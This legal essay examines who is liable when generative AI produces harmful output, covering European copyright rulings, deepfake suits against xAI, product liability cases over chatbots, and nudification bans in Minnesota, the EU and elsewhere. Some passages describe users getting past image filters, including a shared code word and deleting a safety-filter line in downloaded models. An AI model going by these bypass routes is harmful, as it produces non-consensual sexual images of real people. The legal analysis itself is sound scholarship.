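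Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit: Your AI Agent Can’t Violate Hacking Law* (2026) describes an August ruling on a related question in American hacking law. The court held that when an AI agent enters a computer system, a person does the "accessing", not the agent. As the article notes, the hard part is deciding which person that is.

### Munich and London

European courts have been more willing to treat an output as the provider's act. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. OpenAI argued that the users who wrote the prompts were responsible for the outputs. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court held OpenAI responsible instead. It reasoned that the prompts were simple and that OpenAI had chosen the training data, designed and run the models, and was responsible for the models memorising the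 lyrics. The judgment could be appealed, and OpenAI said it disagreed and was considering its next steps.

The court's emphasis on simple prompts leaves room for a different result when the user does more. Someone who pastes in most of a lyric and asks for the rest, or spends an hour getting round a filter, contributes more to the output. In *Like Company v. Google*, a Hungarian court has put a similar question to the Court of Justice of the European Union, asking whether a chatbot's provider is the one reproducing a newspaper article when the user's instruction quotes or refers to that article.

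In London, the picture agency Getty Images complained that Stability AI's image model, Stable Diffusion, sometimes added Getty's watermarks to the pictures it made. Stability said any use of the marks was the user's act. On 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected that defence because users had no control over the watermarks, which appeared because Stability had trained the model on watermarked pictures. She found only a few infringements, all involving older versions of the model. For the earliest versions, she held Stability responsible only where people had used its own online services.

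*Getty* is weaker authority on misuse than it appears. Users don't want watermarks on their pictures, so the judge did not have to consider a user who had asked for the unlawful part. Getty had also dropped its copyright claim over outputs during the trial, after Stability blocked the prompts in question. The London and Munich courts did disagree about whether a trained model is a copy of its training data. Munich held that the memorised lyrics were copies, while Smith held that Stable Diffusion does not store Getty's pictures, and she later gave Getty permission to appeal on that point.

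### Amsterdam and the Asato claim

On 26 March 2026, the Amsterdam District Court ordered xAI to stop generating and distributing nude images of people without their consent, or pay €100,000 for each day it continued. According to King (2026), a lawyer recruiting clients for suits against xAI, the company blamed malicious users and told the court it could not guarantee that nobody would abuse Grok. It also pointed to its new safeguards and limits on free accounts. It is unclear whether xAI has appealed.

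The order treats generating the pictures as something xAI does and can therefore stop. xAI's point about guarantees is probably true of any image model, and it matters for how strictly a court should enforce such an order. A provider hardly deserves the same penalty for a single picture obtained through an elaborate trick as for a service that undresses people on request. But the point does not show that generating the pictures is someone else's act. A newspaper is still the publisher of a libel it prints, even though it cannot guarantee that it will never print one.

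Jess Asato, a Labour member of the UK Parliament, is asking the High Court in London to hold xAI responsible for fake sexualised images of her that users made with Grok. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) believes this is the first English civil claim over intimate deepfakes. Asato filed the claim by early June 2026 under the Data Protection Act 2018 and the judge-made law against misuse of private information. She wants damages, a declaration that xAI acted unlawfully, and an order to prevent further breaches. xAI has denied liability, pointing to its users' prompts.

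That defence may not succeed under data protection law, which places most duties on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to process personal data. A user decides to make a picture of Asato, but xAI decided how Grok would process photographs and ran it as a business. The law also allows joint controllers. For misuse of private information, Asato must show that she had a reasonable expectation of privacy and that it outweighs any competing right to free expression. The Court of Appeal said in *McKennitt v Ash* (2006) that information can be private whether it is true or false, which would weaken any objection from xAI that a fake picture reveals nothing private. Asato must still persuade the court that xAI, and not only its users, misused the information.

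### How much did the prompt specify?

The table shows the likely result for a hosted model. Only the song and watermark rows are directly supported by a European judgment, and the American entries are predictions. "Control" refers to the reasoning of the Munich and London courts, which looked at who trained and ran the model.

| What the requester supplied | What the model supplied | Section 230 | Volitional conduct | Control |
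|---|---|---|---|---|
| A complete text, with a request to repeat it | Almost nothing | Probably protects the provider against a libel claim | The requester makes the copy | Probably the requester's act |
| A colleague's photograph and a request to undress her | The body and the realism | Probably no protection | The requester chose the photograph; the provider's part is open to argument | Probably the provider's act, and the requester's too |
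| The title of a song | The lyrics | Does not apply to copyright | Disputed: the requester asked, but the developer chose the training data | The provider's act (*GEMA*) |
| A neutral question about a real person | An invented accusation | Probably no protection | Not a copyright claim | Probably the provider's act |
| A description of an ordinary scene | A picture with an agency's watermark | Does not apply to trade marks | Not a copyright claim if only the mark is at issue | The provider's act (*Getty*) |

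## Is a model that fails to refuse a defective product?

A victim can also sue over how a provider built its model, whatever courts decide about who created the output. Under American product liability law, a model that fails to refuse may be defective if a feasible safeguard would have prevented the harm at a reasonable cost. One bad output does not prove a defect, because no filter catches everything. The theory fits Grok fairly well, since xAI ran the model itself and allegedly left out safeguards that its competitors used. The plaintiffs still have to persuade a court that Grok is a product and that product liability covers humiliation without physical injury.

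### The safer design

A design defect is a flaw in a product's design, so every copy has it. The best-known statement of the rule on design defects is section 2(b) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a 1998 summary of American law. Under it, a product is defective in design if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks and omitting that alternative makes the product not reasonably safe. For example, a carpenter injured by a table saw without a blade guard has to show that the maker could have fitted a guard that would have prevented or lessened the injury.

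Courts judge whether a design was reasonable using the risk-utility test, which weighs the design's risks against its usefulness. They consider how likely and how serious the harm is, what a safer design would cost, and whether it would make the product worse. A filter makes an image model worse when it blocks lawful pictures. Suppose a filter costs $3 million a year to run and blocks two million lawful pictures that users value at 50 cents each, for a total cost of $4 million. If it prevents 10,000 unlawful pictures, it is worth installing as long as each would have done more than $400 of harm on average. These figures are invented, and a jury would find the harm per picture very hard to estimate, but a provider that never tested a filter will have trouble showing that one would have cost too much.

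States differ on who has to prove what. South Carolina requires the plaintiff to show a feasible alternative design. In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a plaintiff can show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Some states, including Florida, also let plaintiffs win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

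Most of these rules belong to strict liability, under which a company can lose even if its engineers were careful, because the court judges the product. In a negligence claim, the court judges whether the company behaved as a reasonable company would. The two often lead to the same result in design cases, since courts usually judge a design's safety by what a reasonable designer would have done. But strict liability also applies to companies that sold a product without designing it, so it could reach a deployer that resells someone else's model. Negligence does not require a product, so it is the natural fallback if a court decides that a chatbot is a service. Lawyers therefore tend to plead both, as Matthew and Maria Raine did in their *First Amended Complaint* against OpenAI over the death of their son.

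### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Section 19 of the Restatement, as quoted in Mukherjee and Chang's *Operational Agency* (2026), defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". The section also covers other things, such as electricity, if people buy and use them in a similar way. Books have usually failed this test. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software that fails to do its job might be one. A chatbot is hard to classify because it is software that mostly produces words.

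The leading decision on chatbots came from a federal court in Florida. Sewell Setzer, aged 14, killed himself in February 2024 after long conversations with characters on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, and Google. Character Technologies argued that its app was software rather than a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let every claim but one go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about ideas or expression within it. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) gives the app's default settings and lack of safeguards as examples of design.

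The company also argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's output. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but said she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), the free-speech group FIRE objected that developers make expressive decisions when they train and fine-tune a model. A commentary from the think tank AEI predicts that if courts treat chatbot output as protected speech, most tort claims over it will fail unless the plaintiff can meet the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement.

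Conway's distinction between design and expression is harder to apply to a missing refusal than to a missing age check. A refusal works by blocking some content and allowing the rest, so a court that calls its absence a design defect is also deciding what the model should not produce. Such claims could still succeed, because speech can lead to liability in other settings. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered a prize to the first listener to find a travelling disc jockey, and teenagers racing to reach him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. California's Supreme Court held the station liable and rejected its First Amendment defence.

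No appeals court reviewed *Garcia*, so other judges can follow Conway's reasoning but do not have to. Conway refused to allow an early appeal in July 2025, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agreement in principle covered several families' cases. The court then dismissed Garcia's suit, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

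OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in the twelve cases against it that a San Francisco court has coordinated, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). California courts have differed on whether social media is a product or a service. One judge found Facebook more like a service, while a federal judge considered each challenged feature of several platforms separately. A plaintiff can sometimes win without settling that question. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*.

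### Misuse and OpenAI's defence in *Raine*

Manufacturers have to design for some misuse. People stand on chairs to change light bulbs, so a chair should hold a standing adult, but its maker is not responsible if someone uses it to prop up a car. A company can defend itself against a claim of defective design by showing that it could not reasonably have foreseen what the user did.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. In its answer to his parents' suit that November, OpenAI blamed his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the chatbot, as quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, and noted that its terms forbade asking for advice about self-harm. The suit is now one of twelve ChatGPT product liability cases consolidated in San Francisco, according to The Volokh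 Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

OpenAI's terms are poor evidence that the use was unforeseeable, because banning a use shows that the company foresaw it, and a design claim requires only a foreseeable risk. The terms might still help OpenAI argue that the user was partly at fault and that any award should be smaller. That argument would not work against most victims of sexual deepfakes, who did not request the images.

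Misuse is a better defence when a user works hard to defeat a good filter. A company may foresee that some people will spend hours disguising a request and still be unable to stop all of them. The plaintiff then has trouble proving that a safer design was available, because she must identify a practical safeguard that would have caught that request.

### The requester's crime as a superseding cause

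A provider can also argue that the requester's crime broke the chain of causation, making it what American lawyers call a superseding cause. Section 449 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* rules out this argument if the risk of such a crime made the defendant's conduct negligent. Courts have applied similar reasoning to products. In *Price v. Blaine Kern Artista* (1995), a man performing in an oversized George Bush mask injured his neck when someone pushed him. He argued that the mask should have had a harness. Nevada's Supreme Court let the claim go ahead because the maker of a political caricature could foresee that somebody might shove the person wearing it.

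The widow of a man killed in the Florida State University shooting is suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's help to the gunman. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow replies that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

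In another case, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions before he killed his mother and himself. The mother's estate has a similar suit in state court, and both suits plead defective design, according to Courthouse News. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause the federal case to wait for the state one, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports. He left the questions of misuse and superseding cause for later.

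The defence is stronger for the Florida shooting than for Grok's pictures, because the gunman carried out the shooting himself, while xAI's own system made and posted the pictures. xAI can fairly say that the prompt came after its design decisions, but a safeguard against sexual deepfakes is meant to block requests to undress people. If a court found it unreasonable to omit that safeguard, the fact that someone made such a request would give the court little reason to excuse xAI.

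### The class actions against xAI

The main test of the design theory for image models is *Doe v. X.AI*, which a South Carolina woman filed in a California federal court on 23 January 2026. According to her *Class Action Complaint* (2026), she posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on X on 2 January and woke the next day to find that Grok had posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini. She reported it several times a day, but it stayed up until the third day, and more than 100 people saw it. She lost about five hours of unpaid work and worried that her employer would think the picture was real.

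Three more plaintiffs have since joined her, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. Grok allegedly altered a man's shirtless photograph twice and posted at least six pictures of an Ohio plaintiff. The fourth plaintiff alleges that her father used Grok to sexualise images of her as a child, which were not shared on X. The judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, but did not rule on whether Grok is defective.

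The complaint lists safeguards that it calls standard in the industry. Together they are the plaintiffs' proposed safer design.

| Safeguard | How it works | What xAI allegedly did | What makes it hard to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | The developer removes sexual and abusive images before training | Did not use standard methods | A model can learn about bikinis from ordinary beach photographs |
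| Red-teaming | Outside experts try to defeat the safeguards before release | Did not do it adequately | Testing prevents harm only if the company fixes what the testers find |
| Prompt filter | Software blocks requests likely to produce a deepfake | Did not apply one properly on X | Users can choose harmless-looking words |
| System prompt | The model receives standing instructions with every request | Allowed adult sexual content and did not forbid deepfakes of women | The instructions must have governed image requests |
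| Output classifier | Software checks the finished picture before anyone sees it | Did not use one, or used one badly | It must distinguish a real person from an invented one |

The plaintiffs' strongest claim of a defect seems to be that Grok lacked an output classifier. When a user asked Grok to edit a photograph, xAI had both the original and the result, so it could have checked whether the edit had left a clothed person nearly undressed. Red-teaming is a process rather than a part of the product, so its absence fits the negligence claim better than the strict liability claim.

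The complaint also proposes that Grok should not post deepfakes publicly, and that it should delete its own posts when the person shown asks. Deletion may be the most persuasive proposal in the first plaintiff's case, because it takes few resources, does not depend on spotting every bad request in advance, and could have removed her picture within minutes instead of days.

### What the plaintiffs must still prove

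Plaintiffs should not find it very difficult to show that a safer design was feasible. Competitors used several of these safeguards, and AI Forensics found that the share of @Grok images showing people in minimal attire fell sharply after xAI's changes in January. Federal evidence rules generally stop plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove that the earlier design was defective, but allow them to use it to prove feasibility if xAI disputes that. The complaint also alleges that xAI's restrictions of 15 January applied in some countries, including the United Kingdom, but did not stop such pictures in the United States. If that is true, xAI will have trouble arguing that it could not have offered South Carolinians the same protection.

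Some lawyers doubt that the usual design analysis works for generative models. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that developers cannot say precisely why a model makes the choices it does. That makes it hard to trace a bad sentence to a flaw in training, but it matters much less for a filter placed around the model. A company can measure how many bad pictures the filter catches and how many good ones it blocks, even if nobody understands how the model made them.

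Causation is harder to prove, because each plaintiff has to show that the proposed design would probably have stopped or limited the harm from her own picture. The complaint alleges of nearly every safeguard that the deepfakes would never have existed if xAI had used it. That cannot be true of red-teaming alone and is doubtful for data filtering. A filter that blocks only nudity would have allowed an image of a bikini, so the first plaintiff needs to propose a stricter one that blocks revealing edits of real people. xAI will presumably look for rival tools that would have made the same edit.

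The kind of injury the plaintiffs allege may be the biggest obstacle to their product claims. Product liability developed mainly to compensate people for physical injury and damaged property, and courts are cautious about awarding money for emotional distress alone. The complaint alleges lost time, distress, harassment, lost privacy and damage to reputation, which fit better with some of its other claims, including defamation and commercial use of a person's likeness. Its alternative claim of a manufacturing defect is weak, because such a defect means that a product departed from its intended design, and the plaintiffs mainly argue that Grok was built to behave as it did.

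xAI may also raise Section 230 and the First Amendment. The plaintiffs' answer will be that they are challenging xAI's own choices about safeguards, much as Garcia challenged the design of Character.AI.

The separate class action for people pictured as minors includes claims that do not require Grok to be a product. Its lawyers at Lieff Cabraser rely partly on Masha's Law, a federal statute that lets victims of child sexual exploitation sue, and on federal trafficking law. They allege that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to assume "good intent" when users mentioned a "girl" or "teenage" subject. That instruction would also be useful evidence of negligence, because it would show that xAI had considered such requests and chosen to give users the benefit of the doubt.

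State governments can also avoid some of these difficulties. Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November over Grok's safeguards. Oregon argues that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*).

### Stability AI as an upstream developer

In July 2026 the plaintiffs in the minors' case added Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, as a defendant, and two new plaintiffs joined. One alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abusive images from a photograph taken when she was 11. According to SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai's Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that Stability trained Stable Diffusion 1.0 on a dataset containing explicit material and released it with classifiers that other developers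 could bypass. They also allege that it then introduced stronger safeguards but weakened them after users complained, which encouraged people to build modified apps.

Stability's best defence is that other people changed its product. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not responsible for a safe machine that somebody else had made dangerous, even if it could have foreseen the change. The same court was less forgiving of a forklift maker in *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), because there was evidence that the maker had designed the forklift to be used without its removable overhead guard. A classifier that users can switch off looks more like the removable guard than the gate. Removing sexual images before training would have been a safer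 design and harder for users to undo.

Stability's alleged retreat from stronger safeguards could help both sides. It suggests that a safer version was feasible, since the company had built one, but the complaints suggest that the safeguards made the model less useful for some lawful work. A court would have to decide how much of that lost usefulness mattered. It would also have to consider what was feasible when each version was released, because Stability cannot recall copies people already downloaded.

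*Garcia* gives some support for suing an upstream company. Conway allowed claims against Google because it had allegedly played a substantial part in integrating its models into Character.AI, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Google denied designing or managing any part of the app. Stability's role was different if it only published files and other people built apps from them, so the plaintiffs would do better to argue that the model was defective when Stability released it. They must also trace each picture to a model derived from Stability's, which may be difficult if the app's maker kept no record of which model it used.

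### The EU directive

EU law will soon settle whether software is a product, a question that divides American courts. The new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, expressly treats software as a product, and its recitals include AI systems. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to apply to older ones. A company that keeps updating a chatbot released before that date may therefore dispute whether a later version counts as a new product. The new directive does not bind the United Kingdom, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 defines a product as goods or electricity. It is unclear whether that definition covers hosted software.

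The Directive imposes strict liability, and the claimant does not have to propose a safer design. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take account of reasonably foreseeable use, which under the recitals includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. A provider will probably argue that deliberately undressing a stranger in an image is unreasonable misuse, however predictable. The claimant could reply that people are entitled to expect an image service to have safeguards against it.

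The EU's Product Liability Directive does not cover the harm that many deepfake victims suffer. Article 6 covers death, physical injury, medically recognised harm to psychological health, damage to private property, and lost or corrupted data that the owner did not use for work. A woman who develops a diagnosed anxiety disorder after someone uses Grok to create a fake nude image of her could bring a claim. She could not bring one for embarrassment and a damaged reputation alone, because under the recitals an invasion of privacy does not create liability by itself. She would have to use national privacy law or data protection law instead.

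Victims with a covered injury get help proving their claims. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. That could include a provider's test results and its reasons for choosing one filter over another. If the company fails to disclose what the court orders, the court must presume under Article 10 that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can rebut these presumptions. An American plaintiff can also obtain internal documents before trial, but has no comparable general presumption about complex products.

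Under Article 13, a company whose defective product caused damage remains fully liable to the victim even if another person, such as the requester, also contributed to it. The company can seek a contribution from the requester under national law, but it bears the risk that he has no money or cannot be found. The rule applies only once the victim has proved a defect, so it does not make a company responsible for every crime committed with a reasonably safe model. The company can still seek a reduction if the injured person was partly at fault, which would matter more in a case like *Raine* than in one about deepfakes.

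The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who publishes a modified image model without charge is probably exempt, but a business that builds the same model into a paid app can be liable for defects that were already in the model. It is less certain whether the exemption covers a company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services. The company would have to show that the release was not part of its business. The exemption also depends on whether the model's licence is open-source, since some downloadable models restrict how they can be used.

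## What do statutes aimed at the tool itself change?

A victim who sues a provider for helping a requester has to prove what the provider knew or wanted, and a victim who sues over a defective design has to persuade a court that a model is a product. Some newer statutes avoid both problems by making it unlawful to supply the tool. American copyright law already makes it illegal to sell a device that breaks the copy protection on a DVD, whatever the buyer copies with it.

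Under a statute aimed at the tool itself, nobody has to prove that the provider meant to help a particular requester, or even knew he existed. Most of the difficulty lies instead in defining the forbidden tool. A law that covers only tools built for abuse will miss a general image model like Grok, while one that covers any tool that can be used for abuse may catch companies that did everything they reasonably could to prevent it.

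### Minnesota's ban

Minnesota was the first American state to ban nudification technology outright, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology*, although Texas and California had already passed laws aimed at people who operate such tools. Minnesota's law, HF 1606 (Minnesota Legislature, *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*), defines "nudify" as altering or generating a picture so that it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show. The result must be realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe the body part belongs to the person depicted.

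The ban applies to anyone who "owns or controls a website, application, software, program, or other service". They must not let a user access, download or use it to nudify a picture, and must not nudify one on a user's behalf. Nobody may advertise such a service either. The ban plainly covers xAI for the @Grok account and its own app, and probably covers X Corp. for the chatbot panel inside X. Because it extends to downloads, it could also reach sites that host open-weight models. The ban does not punish the requester, whom other laws cover.

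The person in the picture can sue for up to three times her actual damages, which expressly include mental anguish. This removes the biggest obstacle in the product liability suits against xAI, where most of the harm is emotional. She can also ask for punitive damages, a court order and her legal costs. The state attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, so a hundred pictures could cost a company as much as $50 million.

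The only exemption is for tools that require the user's "technical skill", meaning substantial skill and judgment in shaping the output. The obvious example is photo-editing software used by an experienced retoucher. It is less clear whether downloaded models qualify. Installing one and finding the right add-ons takes some ability, but a court could decide that a user who then types a single sentence has put very little skill into the picture itself.

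HF 1606 makes no exception for consent, requires no particular state of mind and gives no defence to a provider with good safeguards. A Minnesota court might hold that a company does not "allow" what it tries hard to block, but the text does not clearly support that reading. The statute also leaves Section 230 unchanged, so a provider could still claim immunity on the ground that the user created the picture. The court would then have to decide who creates generated content, a question that is still unsettled.

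### xAI's lawsuit

Only one of the 198 legislators who voted on the bill opposed it, and the governor signed it on 7 May 2026. xAI sued on 27 July and asked for an emergency order two days later. Judge Donovan Frank denied the request on 31 July because the company had waited nearly three months (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026). The law took effect the next day. MPR News (2026) reported that xAI had told the court it would suspend features for Minnesota users because it feared fines.

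On 4 September Frank also refused a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked enforcement during the case. He found that xAI had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm, and that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State" (quoted in Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). He did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law*, 2026). Within days he also declined to suspend the law during xAI's appeal (Miller, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*, 2026).

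The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota, granted that suspension on 2 October, after the law had been enforceable for two months. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that xAI had disputed the finding of delay and told the court that Grok has "rigorous protections" against nudifying real people. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. Judges normally consider whether a company is likely to win before suspending a statute, so the order is a mildly bad sign for Minnesota, but it does not show which argument persuaded them. The court does not appear to have ruled on the appeal itself yet.

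### Is a nudification tool speech?

xAI argues that HF 1606 restricts speech because of its content. Courts usually strike down such laws unless they are the least restrictive way to serve a compelling public interest. xAI also says the law is overbroad, meaning that too many of its applications would be unconstitutional compared with its legitimate ones. Its examples include a satirical picture of a politician as a shirtless strongman, pictures made with the subject's consent, and pictures with no nudity in them. It objects that a provider could be liable without fault, even if it bans nudification and enforces the ban. In its view, laws against sharing intimate images, such as the Take It Down Act, would be enough.

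The Minnesota Attorney General replies that the law regulates conduct, namely what a tool can do, and compares nudification software to lock picks. On this view, a more lenient test applies, and the law only has to serve a substantial interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The state adds that xAI cannot rely on its users' free-speech rights, because xAI says it forbids them to make these pictures.

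The comparison with lock picks is open to challenge because a lock pick works the same way on any building, while nobody can tell whether an image tool breaks this law without looking at what its pictures show.

Minnesota has a better argument, which is that the injury happens when the picture is made, so a law against sharing comes too late. Legislators heard from three women whose trusted friend had used their photographs, and those of dozens of others, to make fake pornography. One was six months pregnant when she found out, and another missed two months of work. According to testimony to the legislature, more than half of victims do not know who did it, which limits what any law aimed at requesters can do. The state argues that relying on such laws deals with the damage but not its source.

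On satire, the state says that the definition excludes pictures nobody would believe, and that anyone can still make the strongman picture in a program like Photoshop, where it would be easier to recognise as fake. That seems adequate for most political jokes. Its answer on consent is weaker. The state says that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. But a woman who wants to see how her chest might look after reconstructive surgery can't photograph the result yet. Such uses are presumably rare compared with the abuse, and a court could protect them in a later case without striking down the whole law. The state also points out that xAI gave no figures for the lawful pictures the ban would block.

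The state's brief argues that the law applies when software alters a picture of a fully clothed person to show them in a Speedo. That reading would cover many of the bikini pictures that Grok users requested, but it would also make the statute broader and easier to challenge.

The state answers the complaint about liability without fault by arguing that xAI can evidently identify illegal uses of Grok, since it reported more than 70,000 of them in 2026, and has still failed to stop them. That is a fair point about xAI, but it would be much less fair to a company whose filter failed once in a million requests. HF 1606 treats both companies as violators and leaves it to whoever sets the penalty to account for the difference.

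### The EU's conditional ban

The European Union dealt with this problem by writing safeguards into the prohibition. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added two practices to Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which lists forbidden uses of AI. Both prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026. Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material.

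The Act has its own definitions of "provider" and "deployer". A provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. This includes many companies that offer someone else's model through an app. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

Under the new paragraph 1a, a provider breaks the ban if making this material is "the intended purpose of the AI system". The provider of a general model can also break it, but only if two conditions are met. The material must be a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification", and the system must lack "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards to reliably prevent" it. Those safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse,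 and the provider must be able to correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

The word "reproducible" should protect a provider from liability for a result that nobody can obtain twice. That protection should not extend to results from a harmless-looking code word that users share, as Grok's users did with "floss", because the word works for anyone who types it.

Recital 12, in the regulation's explanatory preamble, lists measures that could count as adequate, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material. A provider will therefore need test results as well as a filter. It will also have to update the filter, since one that was state of the art in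 2026 may not be two years later.

For downloadable models, the original developer's responsibility will depend largely on what counts as significant technical modification. Retraining a model on nude photographs probably counts, which would protect the developer, but deleting the line of code that switches on a safety filter might not. Under the recital, the corrective measures expected of a provider depend on how it released the system, including as open source, so the EU does not expect a developer to recall copies it cannot reach. Developers who publish only a model's parameters may argue that they have not supplied an "AI system", because the Act treats a model as one component of a system.

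A deployer, as the Act defines the term, breaks the ban only by using a system "for the purpose of generating or manipulating such material". An advertising agency would break it by setting out to make a fake nude of a celebrity, but not by getting a nude from an image model by accident. The ban does not cover a man who makes a fake nude of a colleague at home, because he is not acting professionally, so his conduct is a matter for national criminal law.

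The EU ban defines intimate pictures more narrowly than Minnesota's does. It excludes pictures that leave the intimate parts covered, so it would probably not cover the first plaintiff in *Doe v. X.AI*, whom Grok allegedly depicted in a revealing bikini. It also has the exceptions that HF 1606 lacks. Consent makes a picture lawful, and the recital mentions virtual try-on services and medical simulations. Consent is irrelevant for CSAM, but where national law allows it, testers may still check whether a model can produce such material.

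Companies that break Article 5 face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms. The ban does not itself give victims a right to claim damages, but they keep their remedies under national law for violations of privacy and dignity.

### Britain and California

The UK offence, in the Crime and Policing Bill, is aimed at a much smaller group of tools. As introduced in February 2025, the bill made it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a program or file "made or adapted for use for creating" CSAM, with up to five years in prison. Prosecutors do not need to find an image made with the tool or a customer for it. A person who fine-tunes an image model on abuse images is a clear target, but the developer of the original model is not, even if the model can produce CSAM, because it was not made for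 that purpose. In January 2026, during the Grok episode, ministers promised to use the same bill against tools designed to create intimate images of adults without consent.

California's AB 621, in force since January 2026, stays closer to the older law on aiding wrongdoing. It extends an existing civil claim over sexual deepfakes to anyone who "knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids or abets" making or sharing them. Recklessness is easier to prove than the knowledge that American courts usually require. The court also presumes that a company, such as a hosting or payment firm, broke the law if it receives evidence that it is keeping an undressing app running and does not stop within 30 days. Both victims and public prosecutors can sue.

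The last column of the table shows how each law applies to a company that runs a general image model with an up-to-date filter that one determined user defeats.

| Law | State of mind | Are safeguards a defence? | Filtered model that one user defeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota's HF 1606 | None stated | Not in the text | Possibly a violation for each picture |
| Article 5 of the EU AI Act (providers) | An intended purpose, or none if the outcome was foreseeable and reproducible | Yes, for systems with another intended purpose | No violation if the safeguards were adequate and the provider corrects the gap |
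| UK offence for CSAM tools | The maker's purpose matters, because the tool must be made or adapted for CSAM | No, but they are evidence of what the tool was made for | No offence |
| California's AB 621 | Knowledge or recklessness, which the court sometimes presumes after notice | No, but they help to disprove recklessness | Probably no liability |

The EU's rule deals best with a company like xAI. The UK offence probably wouldn't cover Grok, because its developers did not build it to make CSAM, and a Californian victim has to prove what the company knew or ignored. HF 1606 would easily cover Grok, but it gives a careful provider no more legal protection than a careless one. The drawback of the EU's approach is that a provider can't be sure in advance that a regulator will call its safeguards adequate.

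### Shielding developers instead

Some legislators instead want to protect developers from liability for what other people do with their models. American gun makers have had this kind of protection since 2005, which is why Mexico had to argue that they had knowingly aided illegal sales. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework, which does not itself change the law. In it, the White House asks Congress to override some state AI laws and recommends barring states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. States could still enforce general laws that protect children, including laws against generated CSAM.

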